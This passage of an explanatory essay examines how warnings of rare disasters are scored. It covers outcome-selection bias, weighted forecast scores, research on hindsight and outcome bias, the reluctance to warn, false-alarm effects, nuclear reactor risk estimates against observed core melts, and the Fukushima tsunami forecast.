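Over all cases the extremist is by far the worst of the three, but on the largest 5% of outcomes the extremist wins.

Outcomes rarely reach the top 5% without a lot of upward noise. Outcomes in that group average about 2.06, and only a third of that, 0.69, was foreseeable. The perfect forecaster's guesses are therefore too low by about 1.38 on average. The extremist adds 2.5 to the foreseeable part, so their guesses average 3.19, which is too high by only 1.13. That addition happens to offset the noise that put these outcomes in the group, but the extremist has no insight into them. Across the whole simulation, the extremist's best guess is in the top-5% range about 93% of the time.

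Milder exaggeration would pay even better. Someone who added about 1.4 to every forecast would cancel the average shortfall in the extreme cases.

Exaggerators win more easily when outcomes are harder to predict. If forecasters are graded by squared error on the largest 5% of outcomes, adding 2.5 to the forecast beats perfect forecasting once noise makes up more than about 61% of the variance, and adding 1 does so above about 24%. Lerch and colleagues likewise found that when outcomes are highly predictable, the perfect forecaster stays ahead even in extreme cases. The dilemma is therefore worst in fields where outcomes are hard to predict, and they name macroeconomics and seismology as likely examples.

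### Sorting by outcome and sorting by forecast

A scorer can safely check calibration on part of the record if they select cases by what was forecast rather than by what happened. Outcomes average 1 in the cases where the perfect forecaster says 1, but only 0.5 in those where the extremist says 3, which exposes the extremist's bias. Selecting cases by outcome makes the check unreliable, because even a well-calibrated forecaster's predictions need not match the outcomes on average in those cases. A book about ignored prophets has this problem because its author starts from the disasters.

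Asking for probabilities doesn't solve the problem. Lerch and colleagues also had the three forecasters state full probability distributions, and graded them with the log score, with its sign reversed so that lower is better. Over all cases, the perfect forecaster scored 1.22 and the extremist 5.90, but on the largest 5% of outcomes the extremist scored better, 1.88 to 2.30.

Giving disasters extra weight, without dropping the quiet cases entirely, has a similar effect. Suppose a forecaster believes that a disaster has probability *q*, and the scorer multiplies the penalty by *w* whenever the disaster happens. Under either the Brier or the log score, the forecaster's best answer is then

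*wq*/(*wq* + 1 − *q*).

If disasters count a hundred times as much as quiet years, someone who believes the risk is 1% gets the best expected score by forecasting about 50%. As the weight on disasters, *w*, grows, the best forecast approaches 100%.

Lerch and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in real forecasts. They compared four statistical models of US economic growth and inflation from 1985 to mid-2011, using the continuous ranked probability score, for which lower is better. For current-quarter growth, a model whose parameters and volatility changed over time scored 0.292 over the whole period, compared with 0.330 for a simpler baseline. But in the quarters with growth below 0.1%, about a tenth of the total, the baseline did slightly better, scoring 0.654 to the other model's 0.659.

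That lead is tiny and rests on about ten quarters. The inflation results are stronger evidence. When judged only on quarters with high inflation, all four models seemed to predict inflation better four quarters ahead than in the current quarter, which is hard to believe for any forecaster.

### Scores that stress extremes and keep the ordinary cases

A scorer who cares mainly about disasters can give more weight to questions about larger disasters, as long as the weight is the same whether or not the disaster happens. For example, the scorer can give "Will losses exceed $1 trillion?" more weight than "Will losses exceed $1 billion?"

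The threshold-weighted version of the continuous ranked probability score gives more weight to high thresholds. *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel, 2022) explains that putting all the weight above a single threshold is equivalent to raising every lower value to that threshold, in forecasts and outcomes alike, and then applying the ordinary score. Differences between quiet years no longer affect the score, but it still penalizes anyone who predicted a catastrophe in a quiet year. In the simulation, with all the weight on outcomes above 1.64, the perfect forecaster scored 0.018 and the extremist 0.575 (lower is better).

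The censored likelihood score adapts the log score in a similar way. If no disaster happens, the score is based on the probability the forecaster gave to no disaster, and if one does, on the probability given to a disaster of about that size. It also ranked the perfect forecaster first and the extremist last.

Outcome-weighted scores, by contrast, can leave out the cases where no disaster happened and still be proper, because they assess only what the forecaster said about the size of a disaster if one happened. This makes them little use for judging warnings, since someone who gave a disaster a 1% chance would get the same score as someone who gave it 90% if they agreed on how bad it would be.

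Stressing the extremes can also make it harder to tell a better forecaster from a worse one. The threshold-weighted score hardly distinguished the perfect forecaster, at 0.018, from the one who knew only the long-run average, at 0.019. More generally, Lerch and colleagues found that weighted scores were not consistently better than ordinary ones at identifying the better of two forecasts. This is partly because the difference between two forecasts' ordinary log scores measures their likelihood ratio, and when one of the forecasts is exactly right, no test is better at choosing between them than one based on that ratio.

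With very high thresholds, weighted scores can favour the wrong forecaster. If no outcome in the record exceeds the threshold, whoever gave the lower probability of exceeding it gets the better score, whatever the true risk. Lerch and colleagues drew samples of 100 cases from a fat-tailed distribution and compared two forecasts of it. As they raised the threshold, their tests increasingly favoured the forecast that understated the probability of extreme outcomes. Putting all the weight on disasters too rare to appear in the record therefore rewards people who deny the risk, which is the opposite of the bias towards alarmists that comes from looking only at disasters.

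Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues (2019), in *Extreme events evaluation using CRPS distributions*, argue that no average score is suitable for judging forecasts of extremes. Like Brehmer and Strokorb, they show that such scores can fail to detect a wrong tail, even with extra weight on high thresholds. To show how much this could matter, they compare two distributions of water levels, both with a median of one metre. The tails differ only slightly, with α equal to 1 in the first and about 0.91 in the second, but the level that the water exceeds once in a hundred years is 99 metres under the first and 138 metres under the second.

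Taillardat and colleagues also simulated a million cases to see how an average score treats exaggeration. A forecaster who knew the conditions in each case but always predicted amounts 40% too large scored about 7% worse than the ideal forecaster. Another, who correctly stated the long-run distribution but knew nothing about individual cases, scored 14% worse. With an 80% overstatement, the first forecaster scored 23% worse than the ideal and fell behind the second. So even when the full record is scored, someone who knows which cases are dangerous can overstate the danger somewhat and still beat a well-calibrated forecaster who doesn't know which they are.

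As an alternative, Taillardat and colleagues propose comparing the distribution of a forecaster's scores in extreme cases with the distribution for someone who knows only the long-run record. They designed this method for calibrated forecasts, and it needs many extreme cases, which weather services have but people who study reactor accidents do not.

### What one correct extreme call says about a forecaster

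Often the public has no full record to score and knows only that someone predicted a disaster correctly. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that such a success can be a sign of poor judgement. Because extreme outcomes are rare, someone who considers all the available information seldom predicts one. People who overreact to signals predict them often, so they make many of the correct extreme predictions as well as many of the wrong ones. These people can look discerning because they respond to evidence, whereas the extremist in the simulation exaggerates by the same amount every time.

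An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Outcomes again have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and each forecaster sees a signal equal to the outcome plus a random error. Two forecasters have weak signals, whose error has twice the variance of the outcome, so their best forecast is one-third of the signal. One of them gives that forecast, and the other uses the signal itself as the forecast. A third forecaster has a strong signal, whose error has half the variance of the outcome, and correctly forecasts two-thirds of it. An extreme call is a forecast above 1.64, a level that 500 of the 10,000 outcomes exceed.

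| Forecaster | Extreme calls | Correct extreme calls | Mean squared error, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak signal, weighed correctly | 22 | 13 | 0.67 |
| Weak signal, taken at face value | 1,711 | 306 | 2.00 |
| Strong signal, weighed correctly | 220 | 149 | 0.33 |

The forecaster who overreacts has a higher mean squared error than someone who ignores the signal and always says 0, whose error would be 1. Yet the overreacting forecaster makes 24 times as many correct extreme calls as the careful forecaster with equally good information. If a listener knows only that one of these two made a particular correct extreme call, the odds are 24 to 1 that it was the one who overreacts.

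The well-informed forecaster also makes many more correct extreme calls than the careful forecaster with the weak signal. If the three types are equally common, about 65% of correct extreme calls come from people who overreact and 32% from well-informed people. A single success therefore barely changes the one-in-three chance that a given person is well informed. A listener would learn more from whether that person's next extreme call came true. Only 18% of the overreacting forecaster's extreme calls come true, against 68% of the well-informed forecaster's, so a second success favours the well-informed type by nearly four to one.

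Denrell and Fang report that their model fitted the results of two laboratory experiments and the forecasts in a *Wall Street Journal* survey, which asked about 50 economists every six months to predict figures such as inflation and unemployment. Fang told Freakonomics that in seven consecutive surveys, the economists who had correctly predicted extreme outcomes were less accurate overall. *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (Denrell, 2013) reports that the economists closest to conventional wisdom were the most accurate, and that the one with the most correct extreme forecasts had the worst record.

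A post on the investors' blog Daily Speculations criticises Denrell and Fang's analysis of economists' forecasts. According to the post, they counted a forecast as extreme if it was more than 20% above or below the average prediction, and measured how often each economist made extreme forecasts when the outcome was also that far from the average prediction. Economists who did so more often tended to have larger average errors, with a correlation of 0.53. The post objects that the data cover only mid-2002 to mid-2005, and that the measure is biased because people who stray far from the average naturally tend to have large errors.

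The complaint about bias largely restates Denrell and Fang's point that straying from the consensus produces both the occasional success and the poor overall record. It does mean that the correlation can't distinguish people who overreact to evidence from people who guess wildly. The short period is a more serious weakness. Fifty economists predicting the same few figures in the same seven surveys provide far fewer than fifty independent tests, since one surprise in interest rates could produce most of the successes. The outcomes were also not very extreme. If economists expect inflation of 2.5% on average, anything above 3% counts as extreme. The survey is decent evidence about economists who disagree with their colleagues over ordinary figures, but applying the result to catastrophes relies mostly on the model.

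Under this model, people who give extreme warnings can still be right about the danger. In the invented example, 18% of the overreacting forecaster's extreme calls come true, compared with a base rate of 5%. A precaution with a break-even probability of 10% would, on average, be worth taking after such a call. The careful forecaster with the weak signal makes only 22 extreme calls because a best guess leaves out less likely possibilities. If asked for a probability instead, that forecaster would use the same signal to put the chance of an extreme outcome at 9% or more in all 1,711 cases where the overreacting forecaster makes an extreme call.

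## Experiments on how people judge warnings and those who give them

Most people judge warnings informally, usually after they know what happened. Psychologists have measured how much that knowledge distorts their judgement. They have also studied whether fear of being judged this way keeps people from warning at all, and whether false alarms make the public ignore the next warning.

### Knowing how it ended

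Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, gave students a 150-word account of a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkas of Nepal. Some students read only the account. Others also read a sentence that presented one of four endings as the true one: a British victory, a Gurka victory, or a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. All the students then estimated, based on the account, how probable each ending had been.

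Students who did not know the ending gave a British victory an average probability of 34%, while those who believed the British had won gave it 57%. Believing that the Gurkas had won, which never happened, also raised the average probability of that ending, from 21% to 38%. Fischhoff repeated the design with a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two psychotherapy patients, for 24 comparisons in all. In every comparison, students gave an ending a higher probability if they believed it had happened. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points, and the odds roughly doubled.

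Learning an outcome can be a good reason to change one's mind. Someone who hears that the Gurkas won may rightly conclude that mountain fighting favoured them more than the account suggested. So Fischhoff asked 80 other students who had read an ending to answer as if they had not. Their estimates for that ending were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who had not read it. Another 94 students guessed what uninformed students at other universities had answered, and those who had read an ending guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who had not. A board of inquiry faces much the same task when it decides what officials could have foreseen.

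The ending also changed which facts the students thought important. Students who believed the British had won rated the relevance of British officers learning caution "only after sharp reverses" at 5.8 out of 7, while those who believed the Gurkas had won rated it 4.1. Similarly, an old memo can look like a clear signal after an accident, even though nobody could have picked it out from dozens of others beforehand.

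Shifts of this size can make a defensible decision look negligent. In the Atlanta case, students who didn't know what had happened gave one ending an average probability of 11%, while those who thought it had occurred gave it 31%. If a precaution against that ending were worth taking only above a probability of 20%, doing nothing would look right at 11% and wrong at 31%. But no ending averaged less than 6% among people who didn't know the outcome, so the experiments do not show how much hindsight inflates a risk of 1% or less.

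People also misremember their own forecasts. Shortly before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various outcomes were, such as a meeting with Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their answers. They overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened and underestimated the rest. A pundit who sincerely claims to have seen a crisis coming may therefore be wrong about what they thought, so a scorer should insist on a dated, written forecast.

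Later research has found that hindsight bias is small to moderate on average. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham pooled 122 studies in *The hindsight bias* (1991) and found an overall correlation of 0.17. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues pooled 95 in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (2004) and found that knowing the outcome shifted judgements by 0.39 standard deviations. These results are close, since a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to about 0.35 standard deviations. Both teams found particularly large effects for almanac questions, which test general knowledge. Judging an old warning is more like judging a case history, where Guilbault and colleagues found smaller effects.

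Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's own experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. One of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference between judgements made with and without the outcome, with a pooled effect of 0.12 across all comparisons. The other failure also tested for a link with depression, so the two failures may not be independent. Hindsight bias is well supported as an average tendency, but it varies too much for anyone to assume that it affected a particular inquiry or to apply a standard correction.

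In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff concludes that telling people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect on it, but that helping them reconstruct their past perspective might. Munnich, Hoffmann and colleagues note that several researchers have neutralised the bias by prompting people to consider other ways things could have gone. Yet in Guilbault and colleagues' analysis, studies that tried to reduce the bias did not find less of it than other studies did. A scorer who has the documents recording a warning is better off hiding the outcome from the people who grade those documents.

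### Judging a decision by its result

People may judge a decision by how it turned out even when they know exactly how risky it was. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, tested this by telling participants the odds. In one case, a 55-year-old man has chest pain that has forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate. Twenty students rated the thinking behind this and other medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). They gave this physician's thinking an average of 0.85 if the operation succeeded and −0.05 if the patient died.

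Each student rated both the successful and unsuccessful versions of a decision, spaced well apart among 15 cases. Across all pairs, they rated the successful decision higher 44% of the time and the unsuccessful one higher 9% of the time. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should have counted. Seven said no, but their ratings still showed the bias.

In another experiment, 40 people used a scale from −30 to 30 to judge a man who could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. He would learn the result of the gamble whichever he chose.

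| The man's choice | Gamble wins | Gamble loses |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the gamble | 7.5 | −6.5 |
| Takes the $200 | 9.3 | 15.1 |

An official who pays for a precaution is like the man who takes the $200, because both accept a known result to avoid a risk. People thought less of the man's caution when the gamble would have won, and they may think less of a precaution when no disaster comes. Across all the gambles in the experiment, the outcome changed ratings by 9.9 points when the man had gambled and by 5.0 when he had played safe. This suggests that people would judge an official less harshly for a needless precaution than for a risk that went wrong. In politics the opposite could easily be true, because everyone can see the money spent on the precaution.

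Baron and Hershey accept that a bad result is some evidence of a bad decision when judges don't know what the decision-maker knew. Likewise, the absence of a catastrophe is stronger evidence against a warner who gave no reasons than against one whose reasons a listener can examine.

In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one version. On the same seven-point scale, participants rated the decision 1.78 on average after a success and 0.68 after a failure. The gap was 1.10 standard deviations when the physician had decided and 0.77 when the patient had. These effects are larger than the original ones, perhaps because some of Baron and Hershey's students remembered their earlier rating and repeated it. This is much stronger evidence than the original study of 20 students, but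 it comes from one medical story.

Most of the online participants thought that outcomes *should* count, with an average answer above 4 on a five-point scale. Only 44 people said that outcomes probably or definitely should not count, and even they rated the successful decision higher than the unsuccessful one (1.71 versus 0.96). So people who give warnings cannot expect the public to accept "it was only a 5% risk" as a defence just because decision theorists do.

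Aiyer and colleagues cite work by Sezer and colleagues (2016), in which people showed less outcome bias after considering the decision-maker's intentions. The repeated ratings in the original experiment suggest another way to reduce this bias. Before grading a warning about a disaster that did not happen, a judge could write down the grade it would have received if the disaster had happened.

### Why people hesitate to warn

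Someone who warns of a 5% risk will probably look wrong, and may expect to be blamed. In *Crying wolf* (2024), Caviola, Coleman and colleagues ran ten studies with 5,342 participants to test whether this keeps people from giving warnings.

In Study 1, 397 Americans imagined they were experts on biological risks who saw a 5% chance that an extremely dangerous virus would emerge within three years. The virus would kill millions, but they could recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine that would prevent all the harm. Even if each life is worth only $1 million, the vaccine would be worth its price at a 1% chance, so the experts should warn. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their likelihood of warning at 4.56 if the public would know who they were and 5.25 if they could stay anonymous. Their concern about blame was 4.12 if identified and 2.90 if anonymous.

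The gap is clear but not huge. People whose names would be public were still slightly more inclined to warn than not. Other studies in the series tested whether the reluctance is specific to unlikely disasters by comparing a small chance of a large loss with a near-certain smaller loss.

| Who answered | What the average rating measures | Unlikely, larger risk | Likely, smaller risk |
|---|---|---|---|
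| 539 US adults | Willingness to pay for anonymity | 3.67 | 3.24 |
| 498 elected local officials in the US | Preference for signing an article (lower means anonymity) | 3.87 | 4.14 |
| 500 AI researchers | Worry about criticism | 3.56 | 2.96 |

Some US adults imagined a storm with a 1% chance of killing 100 million people, and others imagined one with a 99% chance of killing one million, so the expected number of deaths was almost the same. By default they would warn under their own names, but they could give up a quarter of a month's income to warn anonymously. They were more willing to pay when the storm was unlikely. Another 381 participants, in China, were more willing to pay than the Americans for both kinds of storm. Officials considered either a 1% chance that their municipality would lose $100 million in revenue or a 99% chance that it would lose $1 million. AI researchers who had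 published at leading machine learning conferences compared an unlikely but severe risk from AI with a likely, moderately severe one that was equally important to prepare for.

Holding the expected loss constant makes the unlikely disaster a hundred times as large, so the reluctance could come partly from the size of the claim. Someone who warns that 100 million people might die may fear looking hysterical, whatever probability they give. Varying only the probability would separate its effect from that of size, though the expected losses would then differ.

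The fear of blame seems justified. Caviola and colleagues found that people, including judges and lawyers, considered a decision to warn less justifiable if the disaster did not happen. This matters because courts sometimes decide whether an expert's public statement was reasonable, as they did after L'Aquila.

When a risk had not materialised, participants found the warner more trustworthy and less blameworthy if the warning had stated how likely the risk was. Saying "probably not, but it's worth preparing" thus protects a warner's reputation and makes the warning easier to score. Participants were also more willing to warn when they had objective evidence, such as an asteroid that anyone could see, and when other people had already spoken up.

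However, all the warners were imaginary, and we cannot estimate from ratings of imagined choices how many real warnings go unspoken. A difference of 0.69 points on a scale might mean that one expert in twenty stays silent, or one in three. Participants in Study 1 also knew that decision-makers would take their warning seriously, which real experts can rarely count on. The scenarios left out many of the rewards of warning, such as press attention, book sales and research grants, as well as the pressure an employer can apply. Silence can also be risky, and an official who remembers that the L'Aquila defendants stood trial for reassuring people may prefer to warn too often. The studies are good evidence that fear of blame discourages mild warnings, but not that people warn too little overall.

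### Whether false alarms make people stop listening

Ignoring someone who has raised many false alarms can be reasonable. A reply to the essay *How much should the ideal person cry wolf* imagines a shepherd for whom a wolf attack is 100 times as bad as raising the alarm. For the neighbours, an attack is only ten times as bad as turning out to help. Shouting is therefore worthwhile for the shepherd when the chance of a wolf is above 1%, but helping is worthwhile for the neighbours only when it is above 10%. If the chance is 5%, the shepherd is right to shout and the neighbours are right to stay at home, although nobody has lied or misjudged the risk. The danger is that they will also stay at home when the shepherd has much better evidence, because the shout sounds the same.

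Laboratory work supports including a stated probability in warnings. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, at the University of Washington, had participants play officials deciding each night whether to salt a town's roads against ice. Salting cost money, but not salting brought a larger penalty if the temperature fell below freezing. Participants who received advice with more false alarms followed it less, but slightly reducing false alarms did not significantly improve compliance. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast helped more. Insurance Journal's *How 'Crying Wolf' in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports that people are more likely to trust and follow a warning if it includes a probability.

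The participants played a game with small stakes and could learn the error rate within an hour. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter had already found signs in deaths from real tornadoes that false alarms contribute to people ignoring weather warnings, although a Society for Risk Analysis release, *Bad weather warnings most effective if probability included, new research suggests*, describes the participants' behaviour as the first evidence of this.

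Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared US tornadoes that struck areas with different records of false alarms, adjusting for other influences on the death toll, such as tornado strength. Where the share of warnings that were false alarms was one standard deviation higher, they estimated 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. This is the most direct evidence for a cry-wolf effect, because deaths are easy to count and the tornadoes were real rather than hypothetical. But the areas may differ in ways the adjustment missed. For instance, an area where tornadoes are hard to detect might have both more false alarms and later warnings.

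Surveys of residents have produced conflicting evidence on whether the effect exists and how it would work. Trainor and colleagues (2015) found that people in US counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action, although their impressions of the false alarm rate did not match the actual one. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States and also found no link between the perceived and actual rates. But in their data, the actual rate did not predict whether people took shelter, and those who thought false alarms were more common said they were more likely to do so. They concluded that worries about a complacent public may be overblown. Self-reports are weaker evidence than deaths, since people may overstate how sensibly they behave. But if residents don't know how often warnings are false, it is harder to attribute the deaths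 to a loss of trust.

False alarms at the dam above Carnation, Washington, show how easy it is to misread a single case. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes a resident standing at the edge of her driveway when a siren sounded in July 2020, preparing to face a wall of water. No flood came, and more false alarms followed. One woman told Nautilus that she no longer trusted the siren and would wait to find out whether it was real, which fits the cry-wolf story well. But the mayor, who drove to the evacuation site each time the siren sounded, said that nobody else came. If nobody came even the first time, earlier false alarms can't be the reason people stayed away.

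Frequent false alarms probably reduce compliance somewhat, at least where people hear the same kind of warning many times. Many people still take shelter after US tornado warnings, even though about three-quarters of them are false alarms. Warnings about pandemics or financial crises are rarer and come from many different people. None of this research shows whether one expert's false alarm makes the public ignore another's warning.

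### Which warnings reach the record

If people with mild concerns are more likely to keep quiet, the warnings that reach the public will be more extreme than the views of the experts as a group. Suppose 100 experts study a threat whose true probability is 5%. Ninety estimate it at 5% and ten at 50%. If everyone spoke, the average stated probability would be 9.5%. If all ten of the most worried spoke but only 18 of the others did, the average would be 21%. Someone scoring the public record would conclude that the experts overstate the risk about fourfold, although the average estimate of all 100 overstates it less than twofold.

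These numbers are invented, and the true loss of mild warnings may be much smaller. The direction of the error is more certain, because the same fear of blame is less likely to deter people who believe a disaster is likely, since they expect to be proved right. Others don't mind being wrong in public. Both groups will be over-represented among those who warn, including among the few whose warnings come true.

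Caviola and colleagues simulated experts with different estimates of a risk and found that those who are most worried, or least afraid of blame, can start a cascade of warnings by speaking first, which makes it safer for the next person to speak. A scorer should therefore not count one warning followed by thirty more as thirty-one independent judgements, or assume from the silence before the first warning that nobody was concerned.

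To recover the missing mild warnings, Caviola and colleagues suggest letting experts report their concerns anonymously, with their evidence and a description of their expertise. They also suggest that institutions routinely ask experts about every risk they see, so that answering no longer looks like raising an alarm. Routine questions would particularly help scorers, because they would record low probabilities and cases where experts were right not to warn, along with the warnings. Nobody can build up a track record without a name, but an institution could keep the names private and publish each person's scores under a fixed pseudonym. Listeners would then know how well the person giving a new warning had done before.

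## Reactors and spacecraft: stated risks against counted failures

Unlike most people who argue about disasters, nuclear and rocket engineers have written down small probabilities of failure for machines that then ran for decades. Some of these estimates were meant to reassure and others to warn. A scorer can compare both kinds with the number of reactors and spacecraft lost.

### Estimating the risk of an accident that has never happened

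In the early 1970s, no US commercial reactor had yet had an accident that released much radioactivity, so the government had to calculate the risk of one rather than measure it. The main concern was a core melt, in which the fuel overheats and melts, because only that could release large amounts of radioactivity. Radioactive decay continues to heat the fuel after a reactor shuts down, so the cooling must keep working.

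Engineers estimate the risk of a reactor or spacecraft accident with a probabilistic risk assessment. They first draw an event tree, which starts from an initial failure, such as a broken cooling pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether it works. For each system they draw a fault tree, which starts from the system's failure and works back to the pump failures, valve failures and human errors that could cause it. Pumps and valves fail often enough for engineers to know their failure rates, even if the whole system has never failed.

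Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). Emergency cooling has two pumps, either of which is enough, and each fails 1% of the time when needed. If their failures are independent, both fail 1 time in 10,000. Both pumps also depend on one valve, which sticks 1 time in 10,000. Emergency cooling then fails about 1 time in 5,000, so a pipe break leads to a core melt about once in 5 million reactor-years. Engineers do this for thousands of paths to a core melt and add up the results.

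The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that failures are independent. If one pump failure in ten has a cause that also disables the other pump, such as a flood or a botched repair, this path becomes about six times as likely. *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* (2021) criticises the related assumption that the events which start accidents are independent of the state of the plant's protections. The total also leaves out any path that nobody thought of.

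The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first full assessment of this kind, the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called WASH-1400. Sixty people worked on it for up to three years under Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, or one every 200 years for 100 reactors, and expected most melts to kill nobody outside the plant. They calculated that 100 plants were about as likely to have an accident that killed 1,000 people as a meteor was to kill 1,000 people in a US city. They put the uncertainty in their accident probabilities at a factor of five in either direction, and thought it unlikely that they had overlooked an accident that would change the overall risk much.

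The physicist Harold Lewis chaired a committee that reviewed the study for the NRC. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) praised the method. But according to an NRC summary, the committee could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, and believed that the study greatly understated its margins of error. The committee also found that Rasmussen's staff had evaded some valid criticism. In a statement quoted by the anti-nuclear group WISE International, the NRC then said that it no longer regarded the overall risk estimate as reliable.

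Others thought the study had overstated the danger. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* concluded that the study's results were most likely 12 times too high, and at worst too low by a factor of less than four. The company still agreed with Lewis that the margins of error were too small, by a factor of 13 in its own estimate.

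### Counting core melts

Part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded in 1986, and three reactors melted down at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, counted these as three accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years. The world has run somewhat over 400 reactors since then, bringing the total to roughly 20,000 reactor-years.

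The table gives the observed rates per reactor-year. The intervals are 95% ranges that treat accidents as independent.

| What counts | Number | Reactor-years | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fukushima as one accident | 3 | 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 | 1 in 32,000 to 1 in 2,300 |
| Each melted reactor | 5 | 20,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 12,000 to 1 in 1,700 |
| Also three partial melts at Fermi 1 (US) and Saint-Laurent (France) | 8 | 20,000 | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 5,800 to 1 in 1,300 |
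| US commercial reactors only | 1 | 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 900 |

If Fukushima counts as one accident, the interval includes WASH-1400's figure of 1 in 20,000. If that figure were right for all reactors, the expected number of core melts to date would be one, and the chance of three or more would be about 8%. If Fukushima counts as three accidents, the interval excludes that figure.

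WASH-1400 gave a rate per reactor, so five is the right number to compare with it. But one tsunami caused three of the five melts, so those three carry much less information than three separate accidents would. Multiplying the interval for three accidents by five-thirds roughly allows for this and gives 1 in 19,000 to 1 in 1,400, which only just excludes Rasmussen's figure of 1 in 20,000. The comparison is also unfair to his team, who studied only water-cooled reactors of the kinds used in the United States, not the Chernobyl design. At Rasmussen's rate, the chance of at least one core melt in the US record alone would be 22%.

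Published estimates differ for similar reasons. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counted three to five core-damage events in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, a rate between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 2,000. Benjamin and colleagues estimated that the risk at the time of WASH-1400 was 4 to 10 times the figure in that study. The higher multiple comes from counting only the first 4,000 reactor-years, which ended soon after Chernobyl, and starting or stopping a count at an accident inflates the rate.

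They also suggest that the excess came from accidents with causes that risk analyses had left out. Only Fukushima, in their view, followed a path that risk analysts already knew about. Three Mile Island became a core melt mainly because the control room lacked adequate diagnostic equipment, which WASH-1400 had not taken into account, and the operators at Chernobyl made errors that risk analyses of the time didn't cover. Known paths therefore produced one accident in 15,000 reactor-years, close to Rasmussen's estimate. One accident is weak evidence that the estimate was right for known paths, but the explanation fits Lewis's complaint that the margins of error were too narrow.

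The nuclear industry replies that old accidents are weak evidence of the risk at present plants. Rasmussen's team had already made this point when they warned readers not to multiply their figure by the number of reactors expected in 2000, because safety usually improves with experience. Two of the three accidents did happen in the first fifth of the 20,000 reactor-years, but if the risk had never changed, there would still be a 10% chance of at least two happening that early.

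Smaller accidents provide better evidence of improvement. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), which covers 174 nuclear incidents and accidents since 1946, found that the rate of those costing at least $20 million dropped significantly after Chernobyl, to 2 or 3 per 1,000 plants per year. However, Fukushima, which happened after this drop, accounts for nearly 60% of all the damage since 1946.

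### Who warned about the tsunami

In July 2002, the Japanese government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion published a long-term forecast for the Japan Trench, which runs along the country's north-eastern Pacific coast. The forecast included nearly all the information needed to score it. It gave a 20% chance within 30 years of an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 that would produce a large tsunami. The earthquake could strike anywhere along the trench, including off Fukushima, and the chance for any particular stretch was about 6%.

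The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had prepared Fukushima Daiichi for a tsunami of 5.7 metres, and the reactor buildings stood on ground 10 metres above the sea. In 2008, its engineers applied the government forecast to the site and calculated a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres. Their managers postponed acting on the figure and asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the method. In June 2009, the geologist Yukinobu Okamura told a panel advising Japan's nuclear regulator that the company was ignoring a huge tsunami that struck the same coast in 869. The regulator required no new defences. It learned of the 15.7-metre calculation on 7 March 2011, four days before a tsunami flooded the site to a height of about 15 metres.

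The earthquake cut off outside power to Fukushima Daiichi, and the tsunami it caused disabled most of the backup generators, so a single cause started the accident and destroyed the protections against it. Japan's parliamentary investigation reported in 2012 that the operator and the regulator had both known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the plant's ground level could black it out.

The forecast correctly warned of the danger but greatly underestimated the earthquake, which had a magnitude of 9. TEPCO estimated that a seawall would take about four years to build and cost tens of billions of yen, so a wall approved in 2008 would not have been ready in time. Japan's Supreme Court held in 2022 that a wall designed for the predicted tsunami would probably not have stopped the real one. Watertight doors and generators on higher ground would have been quicker to install.

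The break-even calculation still favours the people who warned. In 2016, the government put the cost of the accident at 21.5 trillion yen. Precautions costing 50 billion yen would break even with a 0.23% chance of averting that loss. At a 6% risk over 30 years, they would pay for themselves even if they had only a 1 in 20 chance of working. To justify forgoing them, the managers needed to believe that the forecast was almost certainly wrong, and nothing they had commissioned by then showed that.

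However, Fukushima was chosen as an example because the disaster happened. Nobody has counted how many other plants received equally alarming forecasts of earthquakes or floods that have not happened. The case is good evidence that TEPCO handled this warning badly, but it shows very little about how often such warnings come true.

### The Shuttle's two losses

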